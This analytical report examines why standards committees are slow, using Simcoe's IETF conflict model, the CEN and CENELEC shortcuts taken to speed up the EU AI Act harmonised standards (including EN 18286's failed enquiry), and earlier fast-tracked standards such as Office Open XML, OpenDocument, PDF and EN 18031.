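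Suppose a committee has two members, and the best new proposal in each round is equally likely to have any quality from 0 to 1. Each round subtracts 0.02 from each member's gain, and neither minds waiting otherwise. If they don't care whose proposal wins, they do best to adopt the first one above 0.8. This takes five rounds on average, so each member gains an average of 0.9 in quality minus 0.1 for the rounds, or 0.8. Adopting the best proposal from the first round would give each of them an average of 0.5 minus 0.02, or 0.48, so the delay is well worth it.

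Now suppose the winner gets an extra 0.3 and cannot share it. The other member will refuse any proposal below 0.9, because it might win the next round. Agreement now takes ten rounds on average. The quality of the adopted proposal rises by 0.05, but each member's costs rise by 0.1. If the winner could hand over half of its 0.3, the other member would again accept a proposal of 0.8, and agreement would take five rounds on average.

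Delay is excessive only if members care whose proposal wins and concessions settle disputes less well than cash would. Simcoe therefore expected academics to take longer, because they have little to trade.

In the model, conflict can also produce better standards, because the committee holds out for higher quality. Simcoe found some evidence for this. Standards that took twice as long received about a fifth more citations, with no such pattern among unendorsed documents. But an important standard may attract both more argument and more citations, whatever its quality. And if members reach agreement by adding everyone's favourite feature, those concessions can make the standard worse.

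### What the control group can't rule out

The control group accounts well for causes of delay that affect both kinds of document equally, such as difficult technology, slow chairs and overloaded reviewers, but less well for careful checking. A company that is about to build a product has much more reason to read a draft standard closely than a document that nobody has to follow. More companies in the group could therefore mean more comments on standards, and more delay, even without a fight over whose technology wins. Simcoe argues that higher commercial stakes without conflict should speed up a decision, because waiting costs more. That is plausible, but a company in a hurry may still want to find the mistakes before the standard is approved.

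TLS 1.3, a later IETF standard that encrypts much of the traffic between browsers and websites, shows what such checking can involve. According to Huitema (2021), *Evaluation of a Sample of RFCs Produced in 2018*, it spent 1,400 days in its working group. During that time participants built and tested several implementations, researchers checked the design with formal proofs, and trials exposed problems when the text was almost finished. This delay looks the same as a long dispute in a table of durations, but it is worth keeping for a safety standard.

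Other weaknesses probably make Simcoe's estimate too low. Authors who meet strong opposition can give up on endorsement and publish their draft as an informational document, which puts a contested text into the control group. One protocol went through 48 versions as a proposed standard before its authors made this switch. Simcoe adjusted for such switches by using words like "must" and "should" in the first version to infer what its authors had intended. This gave the estimate of 12.3 days per point, though with a confidence interval from about 1 to 24 days.

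Unendorsed documents can also involve conflict. Huitema's sample includes an informational document on routing that took more than four years, and participants described the work around it as very contentious. If companies also fight over some of these control documents, the gap between the two groups understates the effect of conflict.

Simcoe's study is therefore good evidence that commercial participation slowed IETF standards, and fairly good evidence that conflict was a large part of the reason. The exact number of days of delay is much less certain.

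### Other evidence on slow committees

The IETF kept slowing down after Simcoe's data end. McQuistin, Karan and colleagues (2021), in *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment*, found that the median time from first draft to publication rose from 469 days in 2001 to 1,170 in 2020. The time a document took was strongly correlated with its number of drafts, so RFC authors seem to have spent the extra time rewriting. Documents hadn't become longer. They referred to more earlier documents and contained more requirements per page, but neither change was strongly correlated with the time they took. The share of authors who exchanged emails with more than 25 others in a year also rose, from 5.5 percent in 2000 to almost a quarter by 2015. McQuistin and colleagues suggest that this extra discussion may explain the delay, though they didn't test whether it did.

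More commercial participation can't explain much of this later slowdown. The private-sector share was already above 80 percent in 2001, so it could rise by at most 20 points. That would add about five months at 7.8 days per point, or about eight months at the 12 days per point that Simcoe estimated for the latest drafts in the study, but the median rose by 23 months. Companies may have fought harder without increasing their share of participants, which the suit-to-beard ratio wouldn't reflect, but there is no direct evidence that they did.

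There is less evidence on committee size. Simcoe's *Delay and de jure standardization* (2006) took a preliminary look at the size, scope and composition of IETF groups, and found that the slowdown coincided with commercialisation. In the bargaining model, a larger committee could speed up or slow down agreement, because each member is less likely to win and so has less reason to hold out, but more members bring more proposals. Attendance at IETF meetings doesn't suggest that crowding is the problem. Average attendance fell from 1,862 in 1998 to 1,064 in 2018, while the median time in Huitema's samples rose from 365 days to 1,221. Huitema suggests that there were probably more people available to review each draft in 1998. His samples contain only 20 documents per year, so they are better for spotting large changes than for measuring them.

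At the end of the 1990s the IETF was known for its speed. Rada's *Sharing Standards* (2000) called it much faster than ISO, and contrasted a standards body that took months to reach consensus with one that took years. The IETF has probably lost much of that advantage. The documents in Huitema's 2018 sample took nearly two and a half years after a working group adopted the draft. CEN and CENELEC report a similar 2.6 or 2.7 years for drafting European standards with no link to a law, although the two counts don't start and end at exactly the same points.

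The IETF has become about as slow as standards bodies that ballot their national members, even though it doesn't hold formal votes. The chair of a working group decides whether there is "rough consensus", which means support from well over half of the active participants. The whole IETF community can then comment, and a steering group reviews the text. Formal voting therefore can't be the main reason standards take years.

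### From internet protocols to safety requirements

Most of the companies in Simcoe's study probably wanted a standard, whereas some companies on a safety committee may prefer to have none. A harmonised standard also has a legal effect that an IETF standard lacks. Both differences give companies more reason to fight over a safety standard, so Simcoe's finding that conflict slows committees probably applies to safety committees too. The estimated delay in days doesn't apply, because it depends on what IETF participants stood to gain and how easily they could trade concessions.

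Formally accredited standards bodies also follow different procedures from the IETF. According to Simcoe's *Governing the Anti-commons* (2013), they get much of their legitimacy from open consensus, while the IETF gets some of its credibility from past success. The American National Standards Institute, for example, accredits only bodies that offer a balance of interests, due process and appeals. These rules give an objector more formal ways to slow a draft than the IETF's do.

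The result for academic and non-profit authors needs the most careful interpretation. In Simcoe's model, their delays are a drawback of having nothing to trade. But if a consumer group with nothing to trade holds out against a weak safety test, the same extra three months could be worthwhile.

### What would a shorter ballot fix?

Not all of the slowdown in the 1990s came from conflict. Between 1993 and 2003, standards took 49 days longer each year, but unendorsed documents, which companies had little reason to fight over, also took 31 days longer each year. Over ten years, that adds about 16 months for standards and 10 months for unendorsed documents. Overloaded reviewers, slow editing and harder technology could all have contributed, and a standards body can do something about the first two.

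Shortening the time a draft spends waiting for a reviewer, an editor or the end of a ballot that nobody intends to contest saves the full difference, but only a limited part of the process can be shortened this way. In Huitema's 2018 sample, documents from the IETF's own working groups took an average of 40 months. Review by the wider organisation and final editing took three to four months each, together about a fifth of the total, and the working groups took almost all the rest.

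Removing a ballot shortens the procedure but does much less to settle a dispute. Suppose three delegations think that a proposed test for hiring software favours one supplier. If the standards body removes the final vote, they can still hold out in the working group, vote against the draft at the enquiry, or appeal. Knowing that the enquiry is their last chance to vote also gives them more reason to settle the matter during drafting, which may then take longer and offset some of the time saved at the end. When the AI Act standards fell behind, CEN and CENELEC had to decide whether the delay came from the procedure or from disagreement.

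## What did the European bodies shorten for the AI Act, and what happened?

Most of the delay to the AI Act standards came before any draft reached a public enquiry, in which the national bodies vote. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and the first draft entered its enquiry 29 months later, on 30 October 2025. The formal vote had not caused any of the delay, because no draft had reached it. CEN and CENELEC still decided that October to skip the formal vote for drafts that passed the enquiry. They also changed how JTC 21 would finish its most delayed drafts, and this change addressed the delay before the enquiry more directly.

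### Two deadlines

In September 2025, JTC 21's secretariat presented its timetable to EU governments (Council of the EU, *Standards in support of AI Act*, 2025). The Commission had originally wanted CEN and CENELEC to adopt the standards by April 2025. In the second quarter of 2025, it issued a new request that moved the deadline to August 2026, when the high-risk requirements were then due to apply. The secretariat expected the first standards in the third or fourth quarter of 2026, so it expected few, if any, to be ready by that deadline.

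The first deadline was hard to meet because the Commission had made its request before the law was finished. The EU published the AI Act in July 2024, 14 months after the request and nine months before the standards were due. According to an article in The European Files, JTC 21 worked in parallel to the political process. It could start on general subjects such as risk management, but it couldn't settle how the standards' clauses matched articles of the Act that legislators were still rewriting.

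Work on some of the standards began late. For example, the standards expert Smith writes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the project for EN 18286, the standard on quality management, was approved in October 2024, six months before the original deadline. ("prEN" marks a draft European standard.) Adopting a similar international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, would have been much quicker than writing a new one. But in May 2024 the Commission's AI Office indicated that ISO/IEC 42001 didn't fully match the Act. One difficulty, according to Smith, is that it lets a company choose from a list of controls, while a harmonised standard can't leave such choices to the provider.

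### Why the drafts were late

The secretariat told EU governments that the standards were delayed because they were technically complex and the first of their kind, consensus took time, and many of the experts who had joined were new to drafting standards. Smith adds that the standards bodies had limited resources and that JTC 21 was one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for its November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) produces for a JTC 21 task group. At that meeting the Commission blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise.

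A committee of 200 people can still lack expertise if few of them have written a standard or tested an AI system for bias. But the Commission's explanation leaves out that it contributed to the delay by requesting standards before the law was finished.

Different standards seem to have been late for different reasons. When JTC 21 receives comments on a draft, the editor proposes an answer to each, and anyone who disagrees can ask the group to reconsider. The risk management draft drew more than 400 of these requests, which suggests real disagreement, although some may have been careful corrections. The datasets draft had too few contributions, and the newsletter appealed for more. The cybersecurity draft was late because the drafting team was rewriting it after a Commission review found that it needed a series of improvements before it could support a presumption of conformity.

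A shorter ballot wouldn't have helped with any of these problems. More writers might have helped with the datasets, and earlier legal advice might have helped with cybersecurity. For risk management, somebody needed to settle the disputed points or leave them out. JTC 21 left some out, setting aside contributions for a catalogue of AI risks to speed up the main standard. In July 2026 a checklist of AI risks was being prepared as a technical report, which gives information rather than requirements.

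### The October 2025 decision

The standards bodies had already tried milder measures. The secretariat told EU governments that it had shortened administrative processing and found more resources. It also asked national bodies to support their new experts and to send only good comments that reflected a national consensus.

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC went further at a joint meeting on 14–16 October 2025. They wanted the standards to be available by the fourth quarter of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. They asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of experts already active on the committee. The group was to finish six of the most delayed drafts and then send them to the working groups "for information and final comments". Each draft would then go to public enquiry as usual.

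For these six drafts, a few members of the working group would finish the text and the whole group would then comment on it, whereas before the group kept writing until its members agreed. That could end a long dispute, much as the neutral party does in Farrell and Simcoe's model. But unlike that neutral party, experts already active on a committee may well have spent two years arguing for one side.

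The boards also decided that a draft with a positive enquiry result would be published without a formal vote. JTC 21 would address the enquiry comments in the next version, which it would start preparing immediately after publishing the first.

The law firm CMS notes that CEN and CENELEC relied on existing rules for this, and that several committee members warned that the measures could undermine consensus. Normally, though, a committee skips the formal vote only after reading the comments and deciding that the text needs no technical changes. Here the boards decided before the enquiry that the changes would wait, whatever the comments contained.

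A known error could therefore stay in the published text. Suppose a national body shows during the enquiry that a bias test for hiring software gives misleading results when few applicants come from a minority. If the draft passes anyway, CEN and CENELEC publish the test unchanged. Once the Commission cites the standard, the flawed test carries a presumption of conformity.

While a text is in final preparation, CEN allows technical changes only if they correct errors that would make the standard deficient and the technical board approves them. This probably covers a wrong formula, but probably not a requirement that is merely too weak. Other technical comments are held for an amendment or revision. CEN also advises committees to keep the formal vote if the full membership approves a draft at the enquiry but the EEA members vote against it.

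The European Commission also changed its own part of the process. Its *General FAQ* describes a review that begins after a standard is published, but at the Copenhagen meeting the Commission's representatives promised to assess every requested standard before the enquiry. National bodies would then know they were voting on a text the Commission could accept, and CEN and CENELEC would be less likely to publish a standard that it rejected. However, a technical change made after the enquiry might need another assessment, which gives the committee another reason not to change the text.

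### What is a yes vote with comments worth?

Suppose a national body likes a draft but wants to change one weak clause, and thinks there is a 60 percent chance the committee would agree. Under the ordinary procedure, it can vote yes and attach a comment. If the draft passes, the committee considers the comment before the formal vote, so the national body has a good chance of getting its change without opposing the standard.

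Under the October decision, a yes vote with a comment achieves no more in the current edition than a plain yes. If the draft passes, the comment has to wait for a later edition, but if it fails, the committee has to rework the text and can take the comment into account. A national body does better to vote no if 60 percent of the value it places on the change is more than the harm from the delay. For example, if it values the change at 2 and puts the harm from the delay at 1, a failed enquiry gives it an expected benefit of 1.2 and a harm of 1. The chance that its vote decides the result doesn't affect the choice, because the vote leads to the benefit and the harm only if it is decisive.

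The promise of a new edition weakens this incentive, since the national body is then voting only to get its change sooner. But EN 18286 took 21 months from project approval to publication and another three to be cited. If a new edition took as long, a weak clause would keep its legal effect for about two years.

So a measure meant to save time after the enquiry could make drafts more likely to fail the enquiry. It also makes the result harder to interpret, because countries that want one correction vote the same way as countries that reject the whole approach. CEN later advised members to vote yes only if they would accept the draft with none of their comments adopted, which means voting no if they need even one correction.

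It is unclear how many members thought like this in the winter of 2025. Smith, writing when the enquiry on EN 18286 opened, still expected further development and a formal vote afterwards.

### EN 18286 and its failed enquiry

EN 18286 was the first of the requested standards to reach an enquiry, and so the first test of the October decision. It sets out how a company should organise itself to comply with the AI Act. A supplier of CV-sorting software, for instance, would need procedures for designing and testing the software, managing its data, approving changes, monitoring it after sale and reporting serious incidents. As Smith points out, "quality" in this standard means compliance with the Act, which surprises people who expect it to mean how good the product is.

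| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Approval of the project |
| June 2025 | Ballot inside the committee |
| 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 | Public enquiry, with a negative result |
| 2–6 March 2026 | Meeting in London on disputed comments |
| 11 June 2026 | Close of the formal vote, with a positive result |
| 12 July 2026 | Adoption by CEN and CENELEC |
| 14 October 2026 | Citation in the *Official Journal* |

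Before the enquiry, the committee had already worked through comments from the internal ballot in June 2025, which CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act* describes as substantial in number. The enquiry brought another 1,288 comments. According to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), the draft missed both approval thresholds, one for the number of members in favour and one for the share of the population they represent.

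Under CEN's voting rules, this means fewer than 55 percent of the votes were in favour, so many members must have voted no. They may have thought the draft was immature, objected to particular requirements, or voted no because a yes would have postponed their comments. The result fits all these explanations, so it isn't evidence that the shortcut caused the failure.

The October decision waived the formal vote only after a positive enquiry, so EN 18286 had to go through the full procedure. The editor drafted answers to all 1,288 comments, and the working group set aside five days in London for those that members still disputed. Five eight-hour days would have allowed less than two minutes per comment, so the method depends on members accepting most of the editor's answers.

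The formal vote did take place, closing on 11 June 2026 according to the catalogue record in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* also describes a standard as out for formal vote after its legal review, and EN 18286 is the only requested draft that fits this description. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) dates the approval to June. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates the adoption to 12 July, which is consistent with the rule that ratification comes one month after a positive vote.

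CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard just before the August 2026 deadline in the Commission's revised request, despite a failed enquiry and a second ballot. The formal vote ended only 20 weeks after the enquiry did. The Commission then took three months to cite the standard, compared with the 2024 average of 1.2 years for the steps after completion. It had reviewed the text before the formal vote, which probably explains much of the difference.

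One standard is not enough evidence that the others would have kept to the same schedule. EN 18286 deals with company procedures, and its drafters could borrow from existing quality management standards. There is less existing work to draw on for a standard that specifies how to measure bias.

### What changed in the text

The iTeh record gives the scope of both the October 2025 draft and the final version. The draft covered the "definition, implementation, maintenance and improvement" of a quality management system for organisations that provide AI systems. The final version leaves out "improvement". It adds that the standard is mainly for organisations that sell high-risk AI systems or put them into service, and that it isn't specific to any sector.

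The added sentence makes the standard's purpose clearer. The standard supports an article of the Act that applies only to providers of high-risk systems, but a company with a harmless AI product could have concluded from the draft's scope that the standard applied to it too. The reason for dropping "improvement" is less obvious, but the committee may have wanted to avoid requiring more than the law does. General management standards usually require a company to keep improving, whereas this one is supposed to help it comply with a law. The draft also contained a separate section on improvement, and the change to the scope doesn't prove that the committee removed it.

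These changes are modest, but if the enquiry had been positive, the standard would have kept the old scope until the next edition. The committee may have made more important changes elsewhere in response to the 1,288 comments. ETUC notes that ongoing projects are confidential, so outsiders can't easily follow how a committee handles comments. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make this work more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

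### The other requested standards

The remaining drafts were at very different stages when the October measures began. The table combines the plans in ETUC's December 2025 newsletter with the progress reported in the February 2026 edition.

| Draft | Plan in December 2025 | Position in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228, risk management | Finish the draft by mid-December | Finished and sent to the Commission |
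| prEN 18229-1, logging, transparency and human oversight | Start the enquiry on 23 January | Sent to the Commission |
| prEN 18229-2, accuracy and robustness | Start the enquiry on 11 February | About to go to the Commission |
| prEN 18281, computer vision | Collect comments on a working draft until 17 December | No news |
| prEN 18282, cybersecurity | Rewrite by Christmas, resolve comments by the end of January | No news |
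| prEN 18283, bias | Working draft by early 2026 | To go to the Commission by 15 June |
| prEN 18284, datasets | Working draft by early 2026 | To go to the Commission by 15 June |
| prEN 18285, conformity assessment | Start the enquiry by February | No news |
| ISO/IEC 24970, logging | Enquiry until 10 February | Enquiry until 10 February |

ISO and IEC lead the work on the last of these, which may support part of the Act's record-keeping requirements if the Commission approves it.

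Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet from July, lists all of these drafts except the one on accuracy and robustness as still under development. The data sheet covers only major projects and gives no status for that draft. By July, JTC 21 had split prEN 18229 into separate parts on logging, transparency and human oversight. The split may have let the committee move ahead with the less contentious parts, but it also means more documents to ballot and assess.

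The data sheet listed only one requested standard, EN 18286, as published. JTC 21 met again in Winterthur on 6–9 October, and on 28 October CEN-CENELEC (2026) still referred to a "final stretch before the publication" of the harmonised standards. There is no sign that, a year after the boards' decision, CEN and CENELEC had published any of the requested standards without a formal vote.

Even under the shortened procedure, the standards on bias and datasets would have been hard to finish by the target of the fourth quarter of 2026. If both drafts reached the Commission on 15 June, five weeks of editing, eight of translation and twelve of enquiry would have lasted until 7 December. That would have left no time for the Commission's assessment, and ratification takes another month. JTC 21 might have gained a few weeks by doing some steps in parallel, but only if both drafts passed the enquiry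 at the first attempt.

The drafting group's effect is harder to judge. ETUC reported in February that work had accelerated significantly since December, and the risk management draft was finished on schedule. But the boards didn't name the six drafts the group was to finish in their announcement. The new calendar also set strict time limits for resolving comments, and several working groups were meeting more intensively, so the faster pace wasn't due to the drafting group alone.

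JTC 21 published one other European standard in 2026, EN 18274 on the competence of professional AI ethicists, which the secretariat didn't list among the standards answering the Commission's request. The draft passed its enquiry with comments in December 2025. In January the working group published proposed answers to the comments, rather than saving them for the next edition, and scheduled a discussion of the disputed ones for 12 February. Dealing with the comments took about two months, for a standard much less contentious than EN 18286.

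### From exception to default

CEN and CENELEC called the October 2025 decision "exceptional and temporary". Within a year they had announced a new procedure for all European standards that also skips the formal vote in most cases, and had made their *Webinar 1 'The EN Development Process'* (2026) mandatory for committee chairs, secretaries and project leaders.

The changes come in two batches. The first, in the last quarter of 2026, shortened ballots and let translation run at the same time as other steps. The second, in the first quarter of 2027, lets a working group start drafting while members are still voting on whether to approve the project, and makes publication the default after a positive enquiry. Each batch applies to new projects and to drafts that reach the relevant stage after it takes effect, so the new rules will cover AI Act drafts that reach those stages late enough.

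| | Ordinary rules in 2025 | October 2025 decision | From early 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards covered | All | AI Act standards | All |
| After a positive enquiry | Formal vote, unless the committee skips it | Publication | Publication, unless the committee makes technical changes |
| Technical comments | Committee considers them before the formal vote | Wait for the next edition | Committee considers them; if it makes technical changes, there is a formal vote |

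The new default is less drastic than the October decision. CEN-CENELEC allow direct publication only if the committee has considered all the comments and agreed to make no technical changes. A member that votes yes with a comment may therefore still get its correction into the current edition. But the new rules are permanent and cover every subject, including toys, lifts and medical devices.

### Do the new rules discourage corrections?

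From 2027, a committee that wants to correct a technical error after the enquiry will have to prepare a final draft and put it to a four-week ballot. The rule has a good reason, since without a vote a committee could make a substantial change that the national bodies had never approved. But it also means that correcting an error takes more time and work than leaving it in place.

A formal vote takes roughly as long for one correction as for twenty. A committee with twenty technical changes will probably accept the vote and make them all, but one that has found a single wrong threshold may decide to fix it later. The rule therefore discourages corrections most when a draft is nearly right, even though a single error can be serious in a safety standard. The technical board can approve late corrections, which might help in the worst cases, but the committee must admit that the standard would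 otherwise be deficient.

The committee also has a reason to describe a change as editorial. Replacing "should" with "shall" changes one word but turns a recommendation into a requirement. Under the old procedure, national bodies could notice such a change at the formal vote, whatever the committee called it.

The time limit could matter even more. The committee has six weeks after a positive enquiry to choose between publication, a formal vote and some other route. If it doesn't answer, the CEN-CENELEC management centre publishes the draft. For EN 18286, a six-week limit would have expired on the fourth day of the London meeting, and for EN 18274, about three weeks before the discussion of disputed comments. Within six weeks, a committee has to know whether it is likely to make a technical change, even if it hasn't resolved every comment. A cautious chair could ask for a formal vote, which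 would use up the time the new procedure is meant to save.

Committees can reduce the problem by finding errors earlier, and CEN and CENELEC say that the new procedure protects the time for drafting and building consensus. But as long as European committees rely on the enquiry to catch many errors, people will often find a mistake only when it has become hard to correct.

Much then depends on how soon the next edition appears. For the AI Act standards, the boards said that JTC 21 would start on it immediately after publication. CEN and CENELEC's description of the general procedure contains no such commitment, so under that procedure a committee that postpones a correction can also postpone the next edition.

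## What happened when earlier standards were approved in a hurry?

ISO and IEC had long approved documents from outside organisations without the usual committee drafting. The best-known case is Office Open XML, the file format behind Microsoft's Word, Excel and PowerPoint. National bodies rejected it in 2007 and approved it seven months later after a bitter dispute. The records of that dispute are unusually complete, but other documents took similar routes with hardly any trouble.

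### How the fast track worked

JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee for information technology, had its own version of the fast track. Under the ISO/IEC rules in force until October 2026, only JTC 1's participating members and organisations with the closest liaison status could submit a document. Ecma International, an industry association that writes IT standards, had that status. Submitters could set their own criteria for choosing a document.

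Other organisations could use a related route for "publicly available specifications", but JTC 1's participating members first had to approve each organisation in a 12-week ballot. They judged how it worked, how it handled patents and whether it would cooperate. Approval lasted two years, and members could extend it by five years at a time. Each document also needed a report explaining how it met JTC 1's criteria for quality, consensus and maintenance.

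Both routes skipped the proposal ballot, the working draft and the committee draft. The document went straight to an enquiry ballot of all national bodies, with 8 weeks for translation and 12 for voting. An editor then proposed an answer to each comment, and the national bodies could discuss the answers at a single meeting, held at least 10 weeks after they received the comments. If they couldn't agree on an answer, a majority of those present decided. If the meeting changed the substance of the text, national bodies had another 8 weeks to vote on the amended version.

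A document could therefore pass in about 20 weeks if it needed no technical changes, and in about 40 if it did. But the rules in force in 2007 were looser. They allowed a document that failed its ballot to go to a resolution meeting, after which national bodies could change their votes, and they did not require anyone to show those bodies the amended text first.

### Office Open XML

Microsoft took its Office Open XML format to Ecma, where a committee that included Apple, Intel, Novell and the British Library worked on it. Ecma published the resulting specification and submitted it to JTC 1 in December 2006. The specification was about 6,000 pages long, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Office Open XML Officially Approved as International Standard* (2008).

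The dates and votes below come from ISO (2008) and from a memo, reproduced in Groklaw's *OOXML Appeals* (2008), in which the heads of ISO and IEC answered the later appeals. The approval thresholds, two-thirds and one-quarter, were the same as today's.

| Date | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 January 2007 | Start of a 30-day check for contradictions with other standards | 20 national bodies replied |
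| 3 April to 2 September 2007 | Enquiry ballot | 53% of participating members in favour, 26% of all votes against; 3,500 comments |
| 25–29 February 2008 | Resolution meeting in Geneva | 1,027 proposed answers to settle |
| 29 March 2008 | Last day for changing votes | 75% of participating members in favour, 14% of all votes against |
| 2 June 2008 | Deadline for appeals | Appeals from Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela |
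| 15 August 2008 | Decision of the ISO and IEC technical boards | Publication could go ahead |

Reading the whole text during the five-month ballot meant getting through about 40 pages a day, including weekends. In an ordinary project, experts would have seen the text develop over several drafts, but most of the 87 national bodies that voted on this one had to form a view on a finished specification that few of their experts had helped to write.

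The meeting in Geneva drew over 100 delegates from 32 countries, according to *Showdown in Geneva*. South Africa said in its appeal that they discussed only 67 of Ecma's 1,027 proposed answers. At that pace, discussing them all would have taken about 15 weeks. Instead, the delegates voted on the rest without discussing them. South Africa compared this to writing the specification's authors a blank cheque, and complained that the vote bypassed experts who had spent hours outside the sessions correcting some of Ecma's answers.

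The delegates had agreed to this method themselves, by 29 votes to none with two abstentions. With five days for more than 1,000 answers, they had few alternatives. Microsoft's *Narrative of the ISO/IEC DIS 29500 BRM meeting* counts 1,014 accepted answers and praises the spirit of cooperation, but according to the headline of *Showdown in Geneva*, most of the answers failed to win a majority. Both claims can be true if many delegations abstained.

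National bodies received the meeting's results on 6 March and had 23 days to decide whether to change their votes. They had the original 6,000 pages and a list of editing instructions, but no text with the edits applied. Only bodies that had responded to the first ballot could take part at this point, according to Holman's *Draft Agenda DIS-29500 Ballot Resolution Meeting 2008-02 in Geneva, Switzerland* (2007).

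Nine of the 41 participating members abstained, so the 75 percent in favour was 24 votes to 8. The draft would have failed again if three of the 24 had voted no. New Zealand kept its negative vote. Scoop's *NZ maintain negative vote on proposed IT Standard* (2008) reported that the country wanted ISO and IEC to publish the specification as a technical report instead of a full standard.

### The appeals

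In four overlapping appeals, the appellants argued that the meeting was too short, that JTC 1 had mishandled the alleged contradictions with other standards, that national bodies had too much to analyse in the time allowed, and that nobody had shown them the final text. Brazil and Venezuela asked ISO and IEC to cancel the result and send the project back to an earlier stage.

The heads of ISO and IEC recommended rejecting all four appeals. According to the memo reproduced by Groklaw, JTC 1 had followed its rules, and the complaint that the final text was missing was "correct but irrelevant" because the rules didn't require one. National bodies were responsible for judging whether they had had enough time, and the memo treats their votes as that judgement.

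The last argument is weak. A national body could have voted yes without anyone there checking the text, perhaps because companies at home already used the format or because it trusted Ecma's editors. The memo is more convincing on the narrower question of whether JTC 1 broke its own rules. An appeal procedure limited mostly to that question can't do much about rules that allow too little time.

None of the OOXML appeals won the two-thirds support it needed from the technical boards to proceed, according to *ISO and IEC Reject OOXML Appeals* (2008). Two weeks later, six ISO members, including South Africa, were publicly questioning the organisation's relevance (Mail & Guardian, *SA joins ISO dissent over Microsoft decision*, 2008).

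### Procedure or commercial rivalry?

Much of the anger was about Microsoft. Its rivals supported OpenDocument, a competing format that was already an ISO standard, and governments were starting to prefer standardised formats when buying software. In a war of attrition, these commercial stakes would count as a very strong vested interest, and a longer procedure might only have given both sides more time to fight.

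To separate the two problems, we can ask which complaints would still apply if a neutral organisation had submitted the same text. Google (2007), which sold a competing office product, made complaints of both kinds. It objected to the cost of implementing more than one standard, which is a commercial and political question, and to reviewers having too little time for such a long specification, which would have been true whoever wrote it. It also claimed that undocumented features and links to other Microsoft formats would stop rivals from implementing the standard. Those claims were technical, and a committee working at normal speed could have checked them one by one.

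By the same test, the skipped discussion and the missing final text were faults of the procedure. South Africa also complained about large companies' influence over national votes, which is only partly a fault of the procedure. Companies can lobby national bodies under any procedure, but lobbying probably matters more when a single ballot replaces most of the technical discussion.

People inside JTC 1 also had doubts about the procedure. Two weeks after the Geneva meeting, its rules group agreed unanimously to ask national bodies for comments on how to handle long and complex submissions, on the groups that resolve comments, and on the fast track itself (ISO/IEC JTC 1, *Meeting Recommendations from the 11-14 March 2008 SWG-Directives Meeting in London*, 2008).

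By 2024 the rules had closed both gaps. A proposal that lost its enquiry ballot failed unless the committee decided on further action, and national bodies voted separately on any amended text. Under those rules, the 53 percent vote of September 2007 would normally have ended the fast track for Office Open XML.

The adoption process that replaced the fast track in October 2026 is even stricter. ISO/IEC now require a four-week ballot on whether to consider the document, which needs a two-thirds majority to pass. If the enquiry then shows that the text needs immediate changes, the adoption stops, so committees will no longer have to settle 1,000 comments in a week to complete one. The document can move to the ordinary procedure only if the submitter agreed to this at the start.

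The chair decides, after consulting the secretariat and the ISO or IEC central office, whether a change is needed immediately or can wait for a later edition. Calling a change urgent ends the quick adoption, while postponing it lets the standard go through, so the chair has an incentive to postpone. The new European procedure creates a similar incentive, although a European committee that wants to make a correction only has to go through another ballot.

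### Was the standard itself a failure?

ISO and IEC published Office Open XML in November 2008, issued corrections in 2010 and published new editions in 2011 and 2012. So the first text needed work, but a specification that long would probably have needed corrections after an ordinary procedure too. An active maintenance group also finds more errors.

The format became ubiquitous, and probably would have without ISO's approval, because Microsoft had already built it into Office. Mistakes in the published text mainly hurt developers who tried to write compatible software from it, while ordinary users could keep opening their documents. But companies change their products to match a safety standard, so a mistake in its text can end up in all of them.

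The fast track also saved less time than its name suggests. Ecma submitted the specification in December 2006, and the boards cleared it for publication 20 months later. That is less than the 36 months ISO and IEC now allow an ordinary project to reach its final vote, but much more than the roughly 40 weeks a document with technical changes needed under the later rules. The procedure skipped the committee stage, and the arguments that would have taken place there came up at the ballot, the meeting and the appeals.

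### OpenDocument and PDF

OASIS, an industry consortium, had submitted OpenDocument in 2005 through the route for publicly available specifications. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 34's *Summary of Voting on DIS ISO/IEC 26300* (2006) is dated June 2006, seven months after the draft's reference date. No national body voted against the draft, and ISO and IEC published the standard before the end of 2006.

Yet OpenDocument 1.0 had a large gap. It didn't define spreadsheet formulas, so two programs could both follow the standard and still interpret the same formula differently. OASIS filled the gap in version 1.2, which became an ISO standard in 2015. A ballot without opposition may therefore mean only that nobody had a strong reason to object. Companies with competing products read a text more critically, so some of the 3,500 comments on Office Open XML may have improved it.

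PDF went through ISO's own fast track, outside JTC 1. Adobe submitted its specification in 2007, only one national body voted against it, and ISO published the standard in July 2008. Like Office Open XML, the specification came from one dominant company. But it was about an eighth as long, and Adobe had published its specifications for years, which let many other companies make software that read and wrote PDF files. Those companies had tested the text by building from it, and most of them gained from a standard that Adobe no longer controlled.

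The next full version of PDF went through the ordinary committee process and didn't appear until 2017. The fast track was quick because the text already existed, and it couldn't speed up the writing of a new one.

### A legal deadline: EN 18031

The closest European precedent for the AI Act standards is EN 18031, a three-part standard on the cybersecurity of internet-connected radio equipment such as phones, smart watches, baby monitors and connected toys. Unlike the earlier formats, it had to be ready for a legal deadline. The Commission requested it in August 2022, only two years before the EU's cybersecurity requirements for these products were due to apply, on 1 August 2024.

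CEN and CENELEC needed more time, and in 2023 the Commission postponed the requirements by a year, to 1 August 2025. The standards came out in August 2024, the month the requirements were originally due to apply. The Commission cited them in the *Official Journal* on 30 January 2025. The process from request to citation took about two and a half years, compared with the 2024 average of 4.3 years for drafting and citation alone.

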